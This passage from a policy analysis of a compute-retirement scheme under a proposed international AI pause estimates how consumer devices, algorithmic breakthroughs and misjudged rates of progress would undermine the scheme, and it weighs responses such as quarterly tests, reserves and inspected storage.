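If algorithms improved enough, developers wouldn't need AI accelerators and could use the ordinary computers that people own. MIRI considers monitoring those computers morally undesirable, even if it were possible.

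Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. The share is that high partly because small chips have little memory, and data takes far longer to travel between homes than between neighbouring chips in a data centre. The largest successful decentralised training run so far used proper AI chips in several places and reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten concludes that even the Chinese government couldn't enlist 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices in secret.

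That is true today, but the number of devices needed falls each year by a factor of g. If g = 3 and better methods help home computers as much as data centres, matching today's frontier model would take 1.7 to 3.3 percent of all devices after one year. After five years it would take between 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 4,900 devices, a number that a large company or a criminal network might control. On the same assumptions, a run the size of today's largest decentralised one would match today's frontier model in a little over six years (own calculations).

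Phones and personal computers therefore limit what a retirement programme can achieve. If a frontier training run occupies 100,000 H100e (a rough assumption) and 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices can match that, then all of them together are worth one to two million H100e. At g = 3 the legal accelerator stock would fall below that level after about 1.8 to 2.5 years, and from then on most of the world's potential training compute would be in devices that nobody was retiring (own calculations). Almost none of the devices' compute would be usable for a single run, but accelerators could quickly stop being the only hardware that matters.

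The limit on unmonitored clusters, 16 H100e in MIRI's draft agreement, has the same problem. If retirement fully offset progress at g = 3, the whole permitted world stock would fall to 16 H100e after about 12.5 years, or 7.7 years at g = 6 (own calculations). One unmonitored cluster could then be as large as everything governments had meant to leave in service. With the earlier correction for slower research, the stock would stay far larger, with 220,000 H100e left after ten years at g = 3. The size of this problem therefore depends on whether chip shortages slow research as much as the correction assumes.

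Under Plan A, if consumer hardware grew too quickly, governments could put a tradable cap on ordinary chips, or manufacturers could redesign them so that they couldn't train AI models. These measures would be considered once production seemed on track to reach about twice its current level. On present trends that would happen in the mid-2030s.

A trigger based on hardware makes sense if governments are also slowing algorithms, as Plan A intends, but it would come far too late in a programme that relied on retiring chips alone. Doubling the number of devices helps a secret developer as much as 7.6 months of algorithmic progress at g = 3, whereas nine years of that progress would help as much as multiplying compute by almost 20,000 (own calculations). A better trigger would use the quarterly test. The overseer could convert the smallest matching run into the number of ordinary gaming computers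 needed to do it in, say, six months, and start the redesign years before that number became small enough to hide. The redesign would need that lead time because people keep using old computers after new ones go on sale.

### Sudden breakthroughs

The rate of 3x a year is an average that includes occasional large jumps. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for a given performance 7.2-fold, as MIRI notes. That is about 1.8 years of progress at g = 3. To cancel such a jump, governments would have to retire 86 percent of the remaining stock at once. One year into the programme, that would mean cutting the stock from 5 million H100e to about 690,000 (own calculations). A later breakthrough could matter even more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2017 compute levels and estimated the Transformer's advantage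 at about 77-fold, which would take a cut of almost 99 percent to cancel.

The retirement schedule already accounts for part of such a jump, because the estimates of g include the Transformer. Suppose algorithms improve 59,049-fold in ten years, an average of 3x a year, and a single breakthrough contributes a factor of 7.2. In the other nine years, progress would be about 2.5x a year and governments would need to retire only 59 percent of chips annually, but in the year of the breakthrough they would need to retire 94 percent (own calculations). A schedule based on the average would retire slightly too many chips in most years, but the surplus wouldn't be enough to offset a breakthrough that came early.

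A new method may not have an immediate effect, because developers need time to learn how to use it and it may help mainly large models, as multi-query attention does. MIRI still worries that a large jump could come with little warning, whereas a steady rate of 3x would give governments years to see that an agreement was becoming unstable.

The overseer would see a breakthrough as a sudden fall in the smallest matching run. At g = 3, that run would fall from 10²⁴ to 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a normal quarter, and to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in a quarter with a Transformer-sized jump (own calculation). That difference is much too large to be measurement error. But a quarterly test could detect the breakthrough almost three months late, or miss it if testers hadn't tried the right method. Testers could reduce the delay by running a small extra test whenever researchers reported an unusually large gain.

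Governments would still have to agree on what to do about a breakthrough. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring skills while people use it. Because companies have to publish their research, others quickly notice the result, and the scenario acknowledges that it would be "a huge gift" to any secret project. Chinese regulators think the method is fine and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents argue, threaten each other and finally agree to a ban.

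A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes, and that governments will want one before they let a rival cripple their data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement, in which countries muddle through case by case with full information, would be much better than the present situation. It is even more important for a retirement programme to have rules agreed in advance, because banning a published method wouldn't remove it from secret projects, and an argument about cutting 86 percent of the chips could easily last longer than the time available.

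Switching chips off would be faster than destroying them. Plan A would eventually give the United States and China software that could halt the chips in each other's data centres. The two countries could use it on the day of a breakthrough and then spend months deciding which chips to retire. This would only be a stopgap, because an owner who left the agreement might be able to restart the chips.

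Governments could instead prepare by keeping the stock well below the permitted level. To absorb a 7.2-fold jump without exceeding the original effective compute, they would have to start with 2.1 million H100e in service instead of 15 million, and then retire chips at the usual rate (own calculation). Customers would lose most of their service on the first day to guard against a jump that might not come for years. A smaller reserve would be easier to justify. Running at half the permitted stock would cover a twofold jump and would also absorb a couple of quarters of late retirements.

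Retiring chips would do almost nothing to offset a breakthrough that made large amounts of compute unnecessary. MIRI points out that approaches other than deep learning would probably need far less computing power, so its agreement would fail if one of them succeeded. Improvements in fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with relatively little extra training, would cause a similar problem because developers could apply them to models whose weights are already public, using chips that no retirement schedule would have removed. These possibilities are a reason to restrict some research even if the chip programme is working.

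### Planning for the wrong g

Published estimates of g differ so much that governments will probably start with the wrong one. The table shows effective compute after one year as a multiple of its original level (own calculations).

| Rate governments plan for | True g = 3 | True g = 6 | True g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (retire 67%) | 1.0× | 2.0× | 6.7× |
| 6 (retire 83%) | 0.5× | 1.0× | 3.3× |
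| 20 (retire 95%) | 0.15× | 0.3× | 1.0× |

The quarterly test would limit these errors. If governments planned for algorithmic progress of 3x a year and the true rate was 6x, the smallest matching run after one quarter would be 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP instead of the expected 7.6 × 10²³. A test with a 10 percent error might miss the difference. After two quarters the figures would be 4.1 × 10²³ and 5.8 × 10²³, a much clearer difference. By then effective compute would be 41 percent too high, and governments would have to retire an extra 2.5 million H100e. The opposite mistake, planning for 6x when the true rate was 3x, would leave them with 2.5 million H100e too few (own calculations).

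The number of chips is the same in both cases, but the consequences differ. Scrapping 2.5 million H100e unnecessarily would waste about $79 billion at MIRI's 2025 price, and users would lose service. Factories could eventually replace the chips. That would take roughly ten weeks at the 2025 sales rate of about 13 million H100e a year, but much longer in practice, because the factories would have been idle and some of their staff would have left.

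Retiring too few chips does no harm at first and might never do any, since governments can fix the mistake as soon as they discover it. But if the pause collapses or somebody breaks the rules before then, developers will be able to make a larger jump in capabilities, and nobody can undo a training run whose weights have spread. Governments also can't withdraw the algorithms that caused the shortfall. They can only remove more chips, and they have fewer left to remove with each year of progress.

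Suppose governments think 3 and 6 are equally likely, and see a 5 percent chance that the pause will collapse before they can correct an error. Planning for 6 would then be worth it if the harm from the extra overhang exceeded about $1.6 trillion, which is $79 billion divided by 0.05, ignoring lost service (own calculation). People who expect a sudden jump to cause a catastrophe would plan for 6, while those who expect companies to need years to exploit an overhang might not.

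Retiring too many chips has risks that this calculation leaves out. Customers and chip owners who lost more than necessary would press governments to abandon the pause, and ending it would release any remaining overhang. Chips would sell for more on the black market, and any hidden ones would make up a larger share of the world's computing capacity. Safety researchers would also have fewer chips.

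Governments could avoid some of the waste by scrapping only enough chips to match g = 3 at first. They could put the additional chips that g = 6 would require, 2.5 million H100e by the end of the first year, in storage guarded by inspectors from both countries. The inspectors would return the chips to their owners if the tests pointed to g = 3 and destroy them if the tests pointed to g = 6. The host country could seize the stored chips before then, so the two governments would have to set a date for the decision, and probably store the chips without the networking equipment needed to connect them.
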